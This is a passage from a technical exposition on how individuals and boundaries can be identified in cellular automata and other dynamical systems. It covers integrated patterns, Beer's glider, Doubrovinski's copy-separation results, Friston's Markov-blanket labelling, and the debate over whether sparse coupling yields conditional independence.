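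Larger grids are out of reach because the number of ways to partition a pattern grows faster than exponentially with its number of cells. Three cells have 5 partitions, counting the one that leaves them whole, and six cells have 203. The three-by-three square around a glider, taken at three successive steps, has 27 cells and about 5 × 10²⁰ partitions, all for one candidate pattern. Biehl and colleagues also estimate that a table of the probabilities for a seven-by-seven Game of Life over three steps would take about 10³⁰ petabytes. The table could be much smaller, because the 49 starting cells determine everything later and only about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ histories are possible, but the number of partitions would be the same. Biehl and colleagues drew glider collisions to illustrate the question they wanted to answer, whether one glider absorbs another or two gliders produce a new one, but could not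 compute an answer.

Biehl and colleagues think that proofs may be a better way forward than computation, and they have one substantial result. They treat an entire run as a single pattern, score every way of cutting it up, and discard any cut that can be refined without raising its score. The pieces of the remaining cuts are all either single cells or integrated patterns, and they include every integrated pattern in the run. So the patterns whose parts support each other are also the pieces left when a history is broken into parts that support each other as little as possible, which makes the definition look less arbitrary. But Biehl and colleagues know of no independent problem to which these patterns are the best answer, and they concede that without one the patterns might be artefacts of an ill-conceived approach.

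### Beer's glider

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer uses the theory of autopoiesis to define a glider by how it maintains itself, without using probabilities. He first sketched the analysis in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), and Biehl and colleagues summarise his 2015 version. Each update of a cell is a process that takes the states of a three-by-three neighbourhood and produces one new state. Beer sorts these processes into five classes and draws the network that connects them to the cell states they use and produce. If the same relations between processes and states recur at a later step, the pattern is organisationally closed. Its boundary consists of the cells around it whose states must be fixed for the organisation to recur.

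A glider's five live cells touch 17 dead ones, and counting those dead cells as part of the glider gives a unit of 22 cells with a ring of 24 cells around it. Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides the possible perturbations of a glider into destructive and nondestructive ones, and maps how the glider reacts to each nondestructive one. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beer classified all 2²⁴ perturbations, about 16.8 million, by how they change the glider's form, handedness and direction. That total matches the number of possible states of the ring, since each of its 24 cells can be live or dead.

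Beer therefore has a definite boundary for an actual glider, which integration has not yet provided. But he starts with a glider he has already recognised, and Biehl and colleagues object that the analysis is slow and that some of its notions lack formal definitions. The requirement that the organisation recur is also strict, so a glider that gets knocked out of shape and then recovers has lost its identity. Beer considers requiring only the potential for recovery, but then a series of small disturbances could carry the pattern arbitrarily far from the organisation that defined it. If any unbroken closure is enough, a blinker (three live cells in a row that keep switching between horizontal and vertical) could turn into a glider and still be the same individual. Integration avoids this dilemma because it does not require the later stages of a pattern to resemble the earlier ones.

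With a definite criterion for individuals, one can count them. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer tracks the density of gliders in grids with random starting states, and uses the rates at which gliders form, persist and disappear to explain how that density changes.

Exact recurrence can't identify the moving patterns in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells take any value between 0 and 1, because these patterns travel in any direction and their cell values fluctuate slightly. Cool and colleagues note that such a pattern has no predefined boundary, and they identify it by resemblance. They sort its nonzero cell values from highest to lowest, compare the list with a typical one from 5,400 snapshots, and accept the pattern if its list is no further from the typical one than that of the most deviant snapshot. A disturbed pattern counts as recovered once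 its average distance over five frames is back within that range. Sorting discards the cells' positions, so a scrambled copy would pass, but Cool and colleagues found that the test reliably separates an intact pattern from an empty grid, runaway growth or a change into something else.

They also blocked off regions of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them. Three of the four patterns they tested tended to turn away from these regions, starting before any of the patterns' own cells were inside one. Each cell responds to everything within a fixed radius, so outside influence on a Lenia pattern starts beyond its visible edge.

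### Identical copies

Several identical patterns are a harder case for any of these methods. The parity rule, the main example in Doubrovinski's preprint of 24 November 2026, turns any pattern on an empty grid into copies of itself. At each step a cell becomes live if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are live, and dead otherwise. If the grid starts with one live cell, that cell's four neighbours are live after one step. At the second step, each diagonal cell has two live neighbours and the centre has four. Even numbers cancel, so the only live cells are the four that lie two cells above, below, left and right of the centre. The same cancellation occurs each time the number of steps doubles. After 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps the grid holds four copies of the starting pattern, displaced by that number of cells in the four directions, as long as the displacement is at least the pattern's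 width.

Each copy determines the others, so measures of shared information group the copies together. Integration therefore fails to pick out individual copies. If the starting pattern is random and the rest of the grid is empty, a cell and its counterpart in another copy always agree, so the pair scores 1 bit, while two neighbouring cells within the same copy are independent and score zero.

Doubrovinski proves that telling copies apart requires an intervention on one of them, because no analysis of the recorded run can show whether they affect each other. The proof uses two automata whose cells hold two bits each. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, one bit of each cell stays put and the other moves one cell to the right at every step. Suppose two copies of a pattern occupy the stationary bits and all the moving bits are zero. Both automata then produce the same run. But if the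 cells of the left-hand copy are overwritten at random, the new moving bits travel to the right-hand copy in the second automaton, while nothing travels in the first.

Interventions alone are also not enough. In another pair of automata, one moves a pattern along intact, while the other reduces each cell's content to a single parity bit as it moves. For suitable starting patterns, the two runs are identical, and the same interventions have effects in the same places. Telling the automata apart requires measuring how much of the altered content is transmitted.

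### Descent measured by program length

For a single run, Doubrovinski replaces Shannon's measures with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Its definition doesn't require a probability distribution. A thousand zeros have a low complexity, and a thousand coin flips almost always have a complexity close to 1,000 bits. To compare a region at one step with a region at the next, Doubrovinski takes the number of bits needed to compute each region's content from the other's and uses the larger number. A history's score is the highest number for any of its steps, so a ship that gets one new plank at a time has a low score even when none of the original planks are left.

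Histories that short programs can reproduce are too common to define an individual. When the starting pattern is simple, a short program can regenerate the content of any region from scratch, so such histories exist everywhere, including in empty space. The second requirement therefore concerns interventions, in which one replaces the content of a region, leaves the rest of the grid unchanged and runs the rule forward. The region transmits to a later region if, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, a program of at most k bits can compute the replacement from the later region. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region. Two regions are separated if, for at least three quarters of replacements, the later one shares at most k bits of information with the replacement.

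A lineage is a history that a short program can describe and that keeps transmitting perturbations. An individual at a given moment is a group of lineages between which perturbations can pass. If one group becomes two, the individual has divided. Program length matters for describing histories and locating regions. It matters less for the interventions, because Doubrovinski proves that, apart from additive constants, the test for recovering a replacement amounts to Shannon information about a uniformly random replacement.

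These results depend on the threshold k. If k is too small, nothing qualifies as a lineage. If k is as large as the number of bits in the region, a program can contain the replacement itself, so everything transmits to everything and all lineages merge. Doubrovinski uses the range of k over which a division holds, called its persistence, to measure the degree of individuality.

The main theorem applies this to the parity rule. A parent pattern of q by q cells sends its content outwards in four directions, and from step q onwards the four moving squares are separate individuals. This holds for every k from a constant c up to q² − c′, so the persistence is about q² bits, one for each cell of the parent. The constants depend on the programming language, and Doubrovinski gives no values for them, so the range could be empty for a parent of 16 cells.

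The theorem specifies the four squares in advance. Doubrovinski also searches for descendants without prescribing their shape, accepting any connected region that transmission reaches and that is nearly as small as possible. The region must be connected because half of the eastern copy and the complementary half of the western copy together determine the parent, and would otherwise be accepted as a descendant. At sufficiently large powers of two, every descendant region provably overlaps exactly one of the four copies. It is still a conjecture that this search also yields exactly four individuals at all steps from q onwards.

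The computations are small. At twelve steps, Doubrovinski checked which four-by-four squares exactly determine a four-by-four parent. Four squares did so at ten of the steps, and sixteen did so at steps 12 and 20, when the grid contains displaced versions of an earlier stage. For a three-by-three parent, a search over all 9,910 connected nine-cell shapes found only the four expected squares at the tested steps that were powers of two, and extra ones at some other steps.

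Doubrovinski states that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text, while the human author supplied several of the main ideas and directed the revisions. The cancellation behind the four copies is easy to verify by hand, but the longer proofs are new and deserve an independent check.

The parity rule cannot show whether the method finds boundaries. Doubrovinski defines an interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket, under which a region is autonomous if changes inside it fully reach some later region, while changes in a surrounding collar barely reach that later region. For the four-by-four parent and its eastern copy, no information passes from a one-cell-wide collar to the copy at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but up to 12 bits do at other steps. Because the rule is linear, these figures are the same for every four-by-four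 square in every run, whatever it contains, so by this measure no square is a better individual than any other.

A rule with membranes would be a better test, but the simple ways of building one fail. If the membrane is a state of the cells, a random replacement usually opens it. If it is a permanent feature of the rule, one can find the enclosed region from the rule's connections alone, with no information measure. Doubrovinski leaves open the problem of how to build a membrane that repairs itself.

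The preprint does not test a glider either, and there is reason to doubt that one would qualify. If one fills a glider's three-by-three square at random, the square that moves along the glider's expected path will usually be empty a few dozen steps later, because few of the 512 possible fillings turn into a glider heading the same way. An empty square gives no clue to which filling went in. Beer tests whether a glider survives disturbances to its surroundings, whereas Doubrovinski tests whether new content written into a region survives. The parity rule guarantees that any content will survive, but the Game of Life does not.

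## Reading a blanket off the network of couplings

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Karl Friston recorded which parts of a simulated "primordial soup" influence which others, then found a Markov blanket in that network with a few matrix multiplications. This avoided a search through candidate sets or patterns. He wanted to support the larger claim that short-range interactions make Markov blankets almost inevitable and that lifelike behaviour follows from them.

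### The soup

The soup has 128 subsystems, which one can picture as large molecules moving in a plane. Each has a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables x, y and z. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, prints the equations for a slightly altered version. The electrochemical part is

dx/dt = κ[10(y − x) + N] + noise
dy/dt = κ[32x − y − xz] + noise
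dz/dt = κ[xy − (8/3)z] + noise

Without N and the noise, this is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. N combines the x values of all the subsystems within one unit of distance, so neighbours can fall into step. The rate κ differs between subsystems. The position p and velocity v follow

dp/dt = (1 + z/64)v + noise
dv/dt = 2F − 8v − p + noise

The term −8v is friction, and −p pulls everything towards the centre. F is the total force from subsystems within a distance of 1. A neighbour at distance r, whose y differs by d, contributes (8e^(−d) − 4)/r − 1/r², where a positive value means attraction. Two subsystems with equal y therefore attract each other at distances between 0.25 and 1 and repel when closer. If their y values differ by more than about 0.47, they repel at every distance up to 1. In the 2013 version, the attraction depends on the third variable, the noise is stronger,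 and the neighbours' average also enters the electrochemical equations nonlinearly.

Friston also chose a third of the subsystems at random and removed their electrochemical influence on the others. These "closed" subsystems still respond to their neighbours and exert physical forces. He simulated 2,048 seconds of the soup in about a million steps of 1/512 of a second. The subsystems first fly apart, then fall back and jostle one another. Under most parameter settings, the soup settles after about 1,000 seconds. Other settings produce a gas, something close to a crystal, or violent collisions that never die down.

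### From couplings to labels

The labelling procedure has six steps.

1. Build a matrix A with a 1 in row i and column j if subsystem j influenced subsystem i at least once during the last 256 seconds, and a 0 otherwise.
2. Calculate B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms pick out children, parents and co-parents, as in Pearl's recipe.
3. Find the leading eigenvector of B, which gives every subsystem a score.
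4. Label the k subsystems with the highest scores as internal. Friston uses k = 8.
5. Label every other subsystem that B links to an internal one as part of the blanket, and the rest as external.
6. Label a blanket subsystem as sensory if any external subsystem influences it, and as active if none does.

One can find the leading eigenvector by iteration. Every subsystem starts with a score of 1. Each step replaces its score with the sum of all the scores, weighted by the entries in its row of B, until the proportions between the scores stop changing. A subsystem ends up with a high score if it has many links to others that also have high scores.

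A reader can run the procedure by hand on a row of seven nodes, where each node influences only its immediate neighbours and k is 1.

| Node | Row of B | Score after two rounds | Final score (top = 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 | 26 | 0.38 | external |
| 2 | 2 2 2 1 0 0 0 | 46 | 0.71 | sensory |
| 3 | 1 2 2 2 1 0 0 | 58 | 0.92 | active |
| 4 | 0 1 2 2 2 1 0 | 62 | 1.00 | internal |
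| 5 | 0 0 1 2 2 2 1 | 58 | 0.92 | active |
| 6 | 0 0 0 1 2 2 2 | 46 | 0.71 | sensory |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 | 26 | 0.38 | external |

Node 4 has the highest score, so it is internal. Its row of B has non-zero entries for nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6, which form the blanket. Nodes 2 and 6 receive influence from the external nodes 1 and 7, so they are sensory. Nodes 3 and 5 receive none, so they are active.

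When every influence runs both ways, as it does here, the blanket consists of all the nodes one or two links from the internal nodes. Those one link away are always labelled active, because everything they link to is within two links of the internal nodes and so can't be external. The sensory nodes are always two links away. This double layer reproduces the four equations for sparse coupling exactly, whereas a single layer of nodes 3 and 5 would take direct input from both sides. But the double layer comes from the labelling rule and would appear around any group of subsystems with short-range interactions. Friston compares the soup's active subsystems, which sit beneath the sensory ones, to the cytoskeleton under a cell's membrane. The resemblance is weak evidence of anything cell-like in the soup, since a row of seven identical nodes has the same layers.

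The scores also tend to be higher for subsystems that influence others. Friston reports that no simulation produced a closed internal subsystem. Suppose node 4 in the row of seven becomes closed, so that it still responds to nodes 3 and 5 but no longer influences them. It is still in the middle, but its score falls from the highest of the seven to the lowest, 0.35 against 1 for its neighbours. A closed subsystem has no children, so it loses its co-parent links and half the weight of its links to neighbours. In the soup, the closed subsystems did drift to the edge, which is a real effect of the dynamics, but the scoring would have made them less likely to be labelled internal wherever they were.

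If all influences in a network run both ways, B equals 2A + A², which has the same leading eigenvector as A. Including co-parents then doesn't change which nodes are internal, and the procedure selects the most densely connected part of the network.

### The user's choices

In the soup, k = 8 gives 8 internal subsystems, 38 in the blanket and 82 outside. Choosing k fixes the size of the individual in advance, and the procedure always returns one individual, even if the system contains none. With k = 3 in the row of seven, nodes 3, 4 and 5 are internal, the other four form the blanket, and nothing is left outside. With k = 2, nodes 3 and 5 tie for second place, and the choice between them determines which end of the row is external.

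The threshold for counting a coupling matters just as much. Suppose node 7 briefly touches node 4 once during the time window. Friston's rule counts this the same as permanent contact, so node 7 changes from external to active, node 6 changes from sensory to active, and only node 1 is still external. A stricter rule, such as requiring contact for half of the window, would ignore this event, but real influences could then cross the boundary unrecorded. In the soup, interactions stop at a distance of one unit, which sets a natural cut-off. Where forces fade but never reach zero, every pair is coupled, and the user has to decide how weak a force must be to count as none.

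Like a more lenient threshold, a longer window counts more contacts, so the network becomes denser and the blanket larger. A very short window gives a sparser network that may soon be out of date. Friston, Sengupta and Auletta (2014), in *Cognitive Dynamics*, report the same soup and procedure, and describe the window as the last 256 seconds in one place and the penultimate 256 in another. The difference may not matter for a soup that has settled, but they don't compare the labels from different windows.

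Friston accepts that a system can have "a multitude of partitions". An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of its cells. He conjectures that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, those whose states vary least, but concedes that low entropy isn't enough to identify living things, since a petrified stone has it too.

The procedure finds a cut in the network of couplings, a set of subsystems that every recorded chain of influence between inside and outside passes through. In the soup, this cut is a feature of the recorded window. The equations don't permanently rule out coupling between inside and outside, since any two subsystems can interact once they come within one unit of each other. Friston is aware of this and requires the pattern of couplings to change slowly compared with the states. He says a candle flame can't have a blanket because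 gas leaving its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

The network also omits physical forces. Distance is symmetric, so the one-way influences that Friston finds, from active subsystems to external ones, must involve closed subsystems. Closed subsystems still exert physical forces, so an external subsystem may push on an active one without having a link to it in the matrix.

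### Blankets within blankets

Friston extends the procedure to nested levels in the 2019 monograph. He starts with the soup's 896 variables, seven for each subsystem, and takes the couplings from the Jacobian, averaged over 64 time steps. The most densely coupled variable and some of those coupled to it become the first set of internal states, and B determines their blanket. He sets this "particle" aside and repeats the search on the remaining variables until each belongs to a particle. The last variables left usually belong to the blankets of earlier particles, and these become particles with no internal states.

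To move up a level, Friston discards the internal states and summarises each particle by the slow modes of its blanket, the combinations of blanket variables that change most slowly. These modes are the variables for the next round. The 896 variables form 128 particles, which are the original subsystems. These group into 18 larger particles, and then into two. He suggests reading the 18 as cells and the two as something like a colony, but only five of the 18 have any internal states, and only one of the two does. He specified the number of internal states per particle at each level (one, four and one). He calls the method one of many ways to partition a system.

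A simulation can also have nested blankets because its designer put them there. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) do this with 16 simulated cells in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, without running a detector. Each cell carries a model in which it must be one of three types, internal, active or sensory, and each type secretes its own signal. According to the model, internal and sensory cells should not receive each other's signals, while active cells should receive all three. The equations then adjust each cell's type probabilities, secretions and position to reduce the mismatch between expected and received signals.

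Because signals fade with distance, the cells settle into one internal cell surrounded by active cells, with sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues did not specify the positions or the number of each type. The result did not depend on the random starting state, but small changes to how fast signals fade or how easily cells move altered the final arrangement, and sometimes left more than one internal cell. For the nested version, they gave each cell a second set of the same expectations, this time about the role of its whole group, and obtained a similar arrangement of 16 groups of 16. They simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like its average. The simulations show that suitable local rules can build a blanket of blankets, but they don't help find one in a system whose rules weren't designed to produce it.

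*Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2021) applies the nested approach to the brain. *On the Importance of Being Flexible* explains that this approach summarises blanket states by eigenvectors and uses these to construct the states at the next scale up. No known equations give a brain's couplings, so they have to be estimated first. *Parcels and particles* draws on dynamic causal modelling, which infers directed influences between brain areas from recordings. Any error in the estimated couplings carries over to the blankets.

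### Tests on the labelled soup

Friston tested in two ways whether the labelled group in his soup behaves as a unit. In the first test, he closed all the active, all the sensory or all the internal subsystems and let the soup run for another 512 seconds. When he closed none, the group kept its shape. When he closed the active subsystems, they left the interior and the sensory ones moved in. Closed sensory subsystems drifted outwards, and closed internal ones migrated through the blanket and beyond it. He takes this as a sign that the group maintains itself. However, in the original run, the subsystems closed at random had also all drifted to the edge, so one would expect closed subsystems to leave the interior whatever their label. Closing an equal number of unlabelled neighbours would have been a control.

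In the second test, Friston used the electrochemical activity of the eight internal subsystems to predict the motion of each of the 82 external ones over the last 512 seconds. As a control, he reversed the external motions in time, which destroys any real relation to the internal activity. Five external subsystems were predicted better than any in the control, and the best-predicted one was the furthest from the internal group. He puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more subsystems exceeding the threshold, assuming that all 82 are independent and each has a 1 in 82 chance. The probability of five or more is 0.0034, which is still small, but the subsystems aren't independent because they exert forces on one another.

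The prediction also used internal activity from before the motion and up to 16 seconds after it, so the internal states could be responding to outside events, or causing them, without anticipating them. The test shows that inside and outside are dependent, but Friston did not check whether conditioning on the blanket removes that dependence. He inferred the conditional independence from the short range of the forces.

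## When sparse coupling gives conditional independence and when it does not

Friston infers conditional independence from short-range forces. For linear equations with Gaussian noise, one can calculate whether this inference holds. It holds in equilibrium but usually fails away from equilibrium. The remaining dependence may be small, and conditioning on the blanket's history instead of its present state can often remove it.

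### From the flow to the steady state

Let z be the list of all variables, and let

dz/dt = Jz + noise

The entry J_ij of the flow matrix is the influence of variable j on the rate of change of variable i. The noise covariance is 2G, where G is diagonal, so each variable receives its own independent kicks. If the system is stable, it settles into a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. At every moment the flow changes the covariance at the rate JΣ + ΣJᵀ, and the noise adds to it at the rate 2G. In the steady state these cancel:

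JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2G = 0

This is the Lyapunov equation. Now define Q = JΣ + G. The Lyapunov equation says that Q plus its own transpose is zero, so Q is antisymmetric (Q_ij = −Q_ji). Writing H for the inverse of Σ and rearranging gives

J = (Q − G)H

The G part of the flow pushes the system towards more probable states, which offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The Q part moves the system along lines of equal probability, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. When Q is zero, the system is in equilibrium, and its behaviour is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time.

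A steady-state blanket between an external variable η and an internal variable μ requires H_ημ = 0. Sparse coupling requires J_ημ = 0 and J_μη = 0. Multiplying out one entry of (Q − G)H connects the two:

J_ημ = −G_η H_ημ + Σᵢ Q_ηi H_iμ

where the sum runs over every variable except η. If J_ημ is zero, then

G_η H_ημ = Σᵢ Q_ηi H_iμ

So a zero in J gives a zero in H only if the circulating terms on the right sum to zero. In equilibrium they are all zero, so the Markov blanket follows. Out of equilibrium they have to cancel one another, which sparse coupling does not guarantee.

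### Three variables in a row

The smallest example has an external variable x that drives a boundary variable b, which drives an internal variable y:

dx/dt = −x + noise
db/dt = x − b + noise
dy/dt = b − y + noise

Every variable decays at rate 1, both couplings are 1, and each noise term has variance 2, so G is the identity matrix. The variables x and y are not directly coupled. Solving the Lyapunov equation entry by entry, starting with x, which depends on no other variable, gives variances of 1, 3/2 and 15/8 for x, b and y. The covariance of x and b is 1/2, that of b and y is 7/8, and that of x and y is 1/4.

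For Gaussian variables, the covariance of x and y given b is

cov(x,y) − cov(x,b) cov(b,y) / var(b) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24

Dividing by the remaining standard deviations gives a partial correlation of about −0.04, so b is not an exact blanket. The blanket fails because the two circulating terms do not quite cancel. With Q_xb = −1/2, Q_xy = −1/4, H_by = −48/109 and H_yy = 80/109, these terms are 24/109 and −20/109, and their sum, 4/109, is H_xy.

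The sign is negative because y lags behind b. For a given present value of b, if x is high, it has probably been pushing b upwards, so b was probably lower a moment ago. y still reflects those lower values. The present value of b does not show whether b has been rising or falling, but x gives some information about this.

Conditional independence fails only slightly in this case. Conditioning on the boundary b reduces the mutual information between x and y by about 95%, from 0.024 bits to 0.0011 bits. If the coupling from x to b has strength c and the one from b to y has strength d, the conditional covariance of x and y is −c³d/(16 + 8c²). It shrinks quickly as the couplings weaken, but it is zero only if one of them is absent.

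If the influences instead run both ways, with x and b driving each other at strength 1/2 and b and y doing the same, J is symmetric. The Lyapunov equation then gives Σ = −J⁻¹, so H = −J, and every zero in the couplings is also a zero in H. The correlation between x and y is 1/3, and conditioning on b removes all of it.

### The same systems seen over time

The one-way chain does have a path blanket. At each small time step, the probability of the next values is

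p(x next | x) × p(b next | b, x) × p(y next | y, b)

Given the entire trajectory of b, the first two factors depend only on x and the third only on y, so the trajectories of x and y are independent if their starting values were fixed or independent. The history of b shows whether b has been rising or falling, so x gives no further information about y.

In the symmetric system, by contrast, the next value of b is a collider that depends on both x and y, so its factor, p(b next | b, x, y), doesn't split into separate terms for x and y. A standard filtering calculation gives a correlation of about −0.05 between the present values of x and y, given the whole past of b.

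The table adds two other ways to connect three variables. In all four systems, each variable decays at rate 1, the noise variance is 2, and x and y do not directly influence each other.

| System | Correlation of x and y | Given b now | Given b's whole past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: x → b → y, strength 1 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Common source: x ← b → y, strength 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Symmetric chain: x ↔ b ↔ y, strength 1/2 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.05 |
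| Collider: x → b ← y, strength 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Each of the first three systems has one kind of blanket and lacks the other, and the collider has neither. The common source is the most awkward case for finding a steady-state blanket, because sparse coupling allows a boundary variable to influence both sides. Both x and y then depend on b's earlier values, which the present b only partly retains. With strength c in both directions, the partial correlation is c²/(4 + c²), which approaches 1 as the coupling grows. Weakening the coupling doesn't really solve the problem. When c is small, the correlation between x and y is about c²/2 without conditioning and c²/4 with it, so inside and outside are nearly independent given the boundary mostly because they were already nearly independent without conditioning.

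### Neither blanket condition implies the other

Friston's 2013 paper defined a Markov blanket by sparse coupling in the flow, while later papers in the free energy literature defined it by conditional independence in the steady state. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) proved that neither condition implies the other, using two linear systems, each with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable.

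In the first system, each variable decays at rate 1, and every coupling that the sparse structure permits has strength −2/3. The system satisfies all four sparse-coupling equations, but at steady state the entry of H that links inside and outside is −12/85, which corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.15. In the second system, the permitted couplings are −1/2, and the four forbidden ones, including the two direct links between inside and outside, each have a strength of about −0.08. At that strength, the direct influence exactly cancels the dependence through the boundary, so H_ημ is zero. The system therefore has a steady-state blanket even though inside and outside act on each other directly. A detector that tests only snapshots would place a boundary here and miss the direct influence.

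Biehl and colleagues consider a condition from the later literature that forbids most circulation by requiring that Q have no entries between different kinds of variable, except between sensory and active ones. Combined with sparse coupling, this gives a blanket, but it also removes the direct influence of sensory variables on internal ones and of active variables on external ones. The system becomes a chain in which external variables interact with sensory ones, sensory with active, and active with internal. As Biehl and colleagues point out, it is then doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are still sensible names.

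Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). According to Aguilera and colleagues, the reply derives a blanket from sparse coupling only when particular circulating flows are absent, and permits circulation between external and sensory variables and between active and internal ones. Friston, Da Costa and Parr thus concede the main point, that sparse coupling is not enough for conditional independence. Their condition also lets sensory variables influence internal ones directly, which the stricter condition had ruled out.

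Heins and Da Costa call this the canonical form and use it to work out exact conditions. One can see in two lines why it gives a blanket. Put the external and sensory variables together in a group β. Because Q has no entries between β and the other variables, the block of J that describes the influence of internal variables on β is

J_βμ = (Q_β − G_β) H_βμ

Sparse coupling makes the left side zero. The matrix Q_β − G_β is always invertible, because for any nonzero vector v the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to vᵀ(Q_β − G_β)v and the noise part makes it negative. So H_βμ is zero, and internal variables are independent of external ones given the blanket.

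The same algebra shows that the canonical form is a demanding condition for a theory about creatures that perceive and act. The influence of active variables on sensory ones is (Q_ss − G_s)H_sa, and the influence of sensory variables on active ones is (Q_aa − G_a)H_as. Both matrices in front are invertible, so either both influences are present or neither is. If neither is, H_sa is zero, active variables no longer affect external ones, and sensory variables no longer affect internal ones, so the inside is cut off from the outside. The canonical form therefore excludes an organism whose sensors drive its muscles directly and whose muscles affect its sensors only by changing the world. With one variable of each kind and equal noise, the two influences must even have the same strength.

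Nonlinear equations add terms because Q can vary with the state of the system. Heins and Da Costa show that sparse coupling and the pattern of zeros in H still match, barring special cases, if the circulation between any two variables depends only on those two. If it depends on a third variable, two variables can be independent given the rest and still influence each other. They expect the locality condition to suit cells or neurons that interact only with their neighbours, but leave testing this in realistic models to future work.

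### How special the linear systems with a blanket are

A condition that holds only for exact parameter values could still be met often if nature favoured those values. Aguilera and colleagues approach this by writing J = −I + C, where I is the identity matrix and C holds the couplings, and expanding H in powers of C. With equal noise of unit strength in every variable,

H = I − (C + Cᵀ)/2 + (CᵀC − CCᵀ)/4 + higher terms

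Under sparse coupling the first two terms contribute nothing between inside and outside. The third term gives

H_ημ ≈ −(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)/4

for one variable of each kind. Each product is large when one boundary variable influences both sides, so this is the common source from the table. The entry vanishes only if the two products cancel or if each boundary variable feeds one side at most.

Aguilera and colleagues identify two arrangements that pass this second-order test. One is a loop in which external variables drive sensory variables, which drive internal variables, which drive active variables, which drive the external ones. The other has two layers of boundary variables, with the outer layer acting on the external variables and the inner layer on the internal ones. In general, neither arrangement gives conditional independence under stronger coupling, because cycles produce further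 terms.

Sparse coupling does give conditional independence in some systems, such as a circular loop with four equal couplings. In that loop CCᵀ equals CᵀC, so every correction vanishes and H is exactly I − (C + Cᵀ)/2, which has a zero for each pair of opposite variables. Q is nonzero because influence travels around the loop in only one direction, but the circulating terms cancel. Removing the two links through the active variable leaves the one-way chain and an unconnected fourth variable, and the terms no longer cancel.

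Some versions of the theory also require all entries of Q between different kinds of variable to be zero. Aguilera and colleagues find that, even to first order in the couplings, this forces the coupling between any two kinds to be symmetric and removes the influence of active variables on external ones and of sensory variables on internal ones. Only interactions within each kind can then keep the system away from equilibrium. They consider this implausible for living things, which maintain differences between inside and outside by exchanging matter and energy asymmetrically. They conclude that blankets arise only for narrow combinations of parameters.

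Heins and Da Costa reply that whether such systems are rare depends on the expected distribution of real coupling matrices. If Q and H are both sparse, with a few nonzero entries in each row, the products in Σᵢ Q_ηi H_iμ will usually be zero because the nonzero entries seldom fall in the same positions. For example, two rows of 1,000 entries, each with five nonzero entries placed at random, overlap in 0.025 positions on average. As the dimension rises, the probability of no overlap approaches 1. They accept that whether this sparsity is a fair assumption is an open question.

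There are two reasons to doubt that the argument settles the matter. First, zeros in H are the conditional independences that the argument is meant to establish, so assuming that H is sparse assumes much of the conclusion. Sparse couplings do not guarantee a sparse H. In the one-way chain, J has a zero wherever it can without breaking the chain, yet every off-diagonal entry of Q and H is nonzero. Second, local interactions do not put the nonzero entries in random places. Variables on opposite sides of a thin boundary share neighbours in the boundary, so their rows will overlap more often than random rows. The argument works best for pairs that are far apart, whose independence nobody disputes. Heins and Da Costa also say they generally agree with their critics that causal coupling has no straightforward relationship to conditional independence.

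A separate objection concerns the claim that states inside a blanket infer the states outside it. Biehl and colleagues give systems that satisfy both blanket conditions but violate the lemma that supports this claim in Friston's 2013 paper. Even where the lemma holds, the beliefs attributed to the internal state can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities of the external state. The reply to this objection limits the claim to averages, but Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable system that spirals in towards zero although its average flow, given the state of the blanket, points away from zero. Detecting a blanket is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that anything inside it performs inference.

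### Two nonlinear models away from equilibrium

According to Aguilera and his co-authors, Friston responded to the linear analysis by arguing that linear equations and thermodynamic equilibrium describe living systems poorly. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested two standard nonlinear models. Its co-authors include Conor Heins, who also wrote the reply to the linear analysis. Both models have six variables and no direct coupling between inside and outside, and the paper estimates or calculates I(x;y|b) directly for each.

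The first model consists of two Lorenz systems, each with three variables. Two of each system's variables are internal or external, and the third belongs to the blanket. The two blanket variables influence each other:

db₁/dt = 10(x₁ − χb₂ − (1 − χ)b₁)

The other blanket variable follows the mirror-image equation. The systems are coupled when χ = 0.5 and separate when χ = 0. An earlier paper by Friston, Heins and others reported a blanket in this system after approximating its steady state with a Gaussian.

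Aguilera and colleagues avoided that approximation. They simulated ten million runs from random starting points and estimated the conditional mutual information from a histogram of the six variables, with 25 bins per variable. It was clearly positive for the coupled systems and near zero for the separated ones. The histogram has about 244 million cells, far more than the number of runs, which tends to inflate such estimates. The separated systems are a good but imperfect control for this, because coupling changes which cells the runs visit. Aguilera and colleagues note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the Gaussian approximation. This matters for detectors, because a Gaussian estimate can miss dependence that doesn't appear in the covariances.

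The second model is a kinetic Ising model, a network of six units called spins, each with the value +1 or −1. At each step one spin updates, and it is more likely to take the sign of the summed influence of the others. The network has only 64 possible states, so the calculation can be exact, without sampling. The researchers drew the couplings from a Gaussian distribution with mean J₀/6 and standard deviation ΔJ/√6, and repeated the calculation for 10,000 random networks across a range of noise levels.

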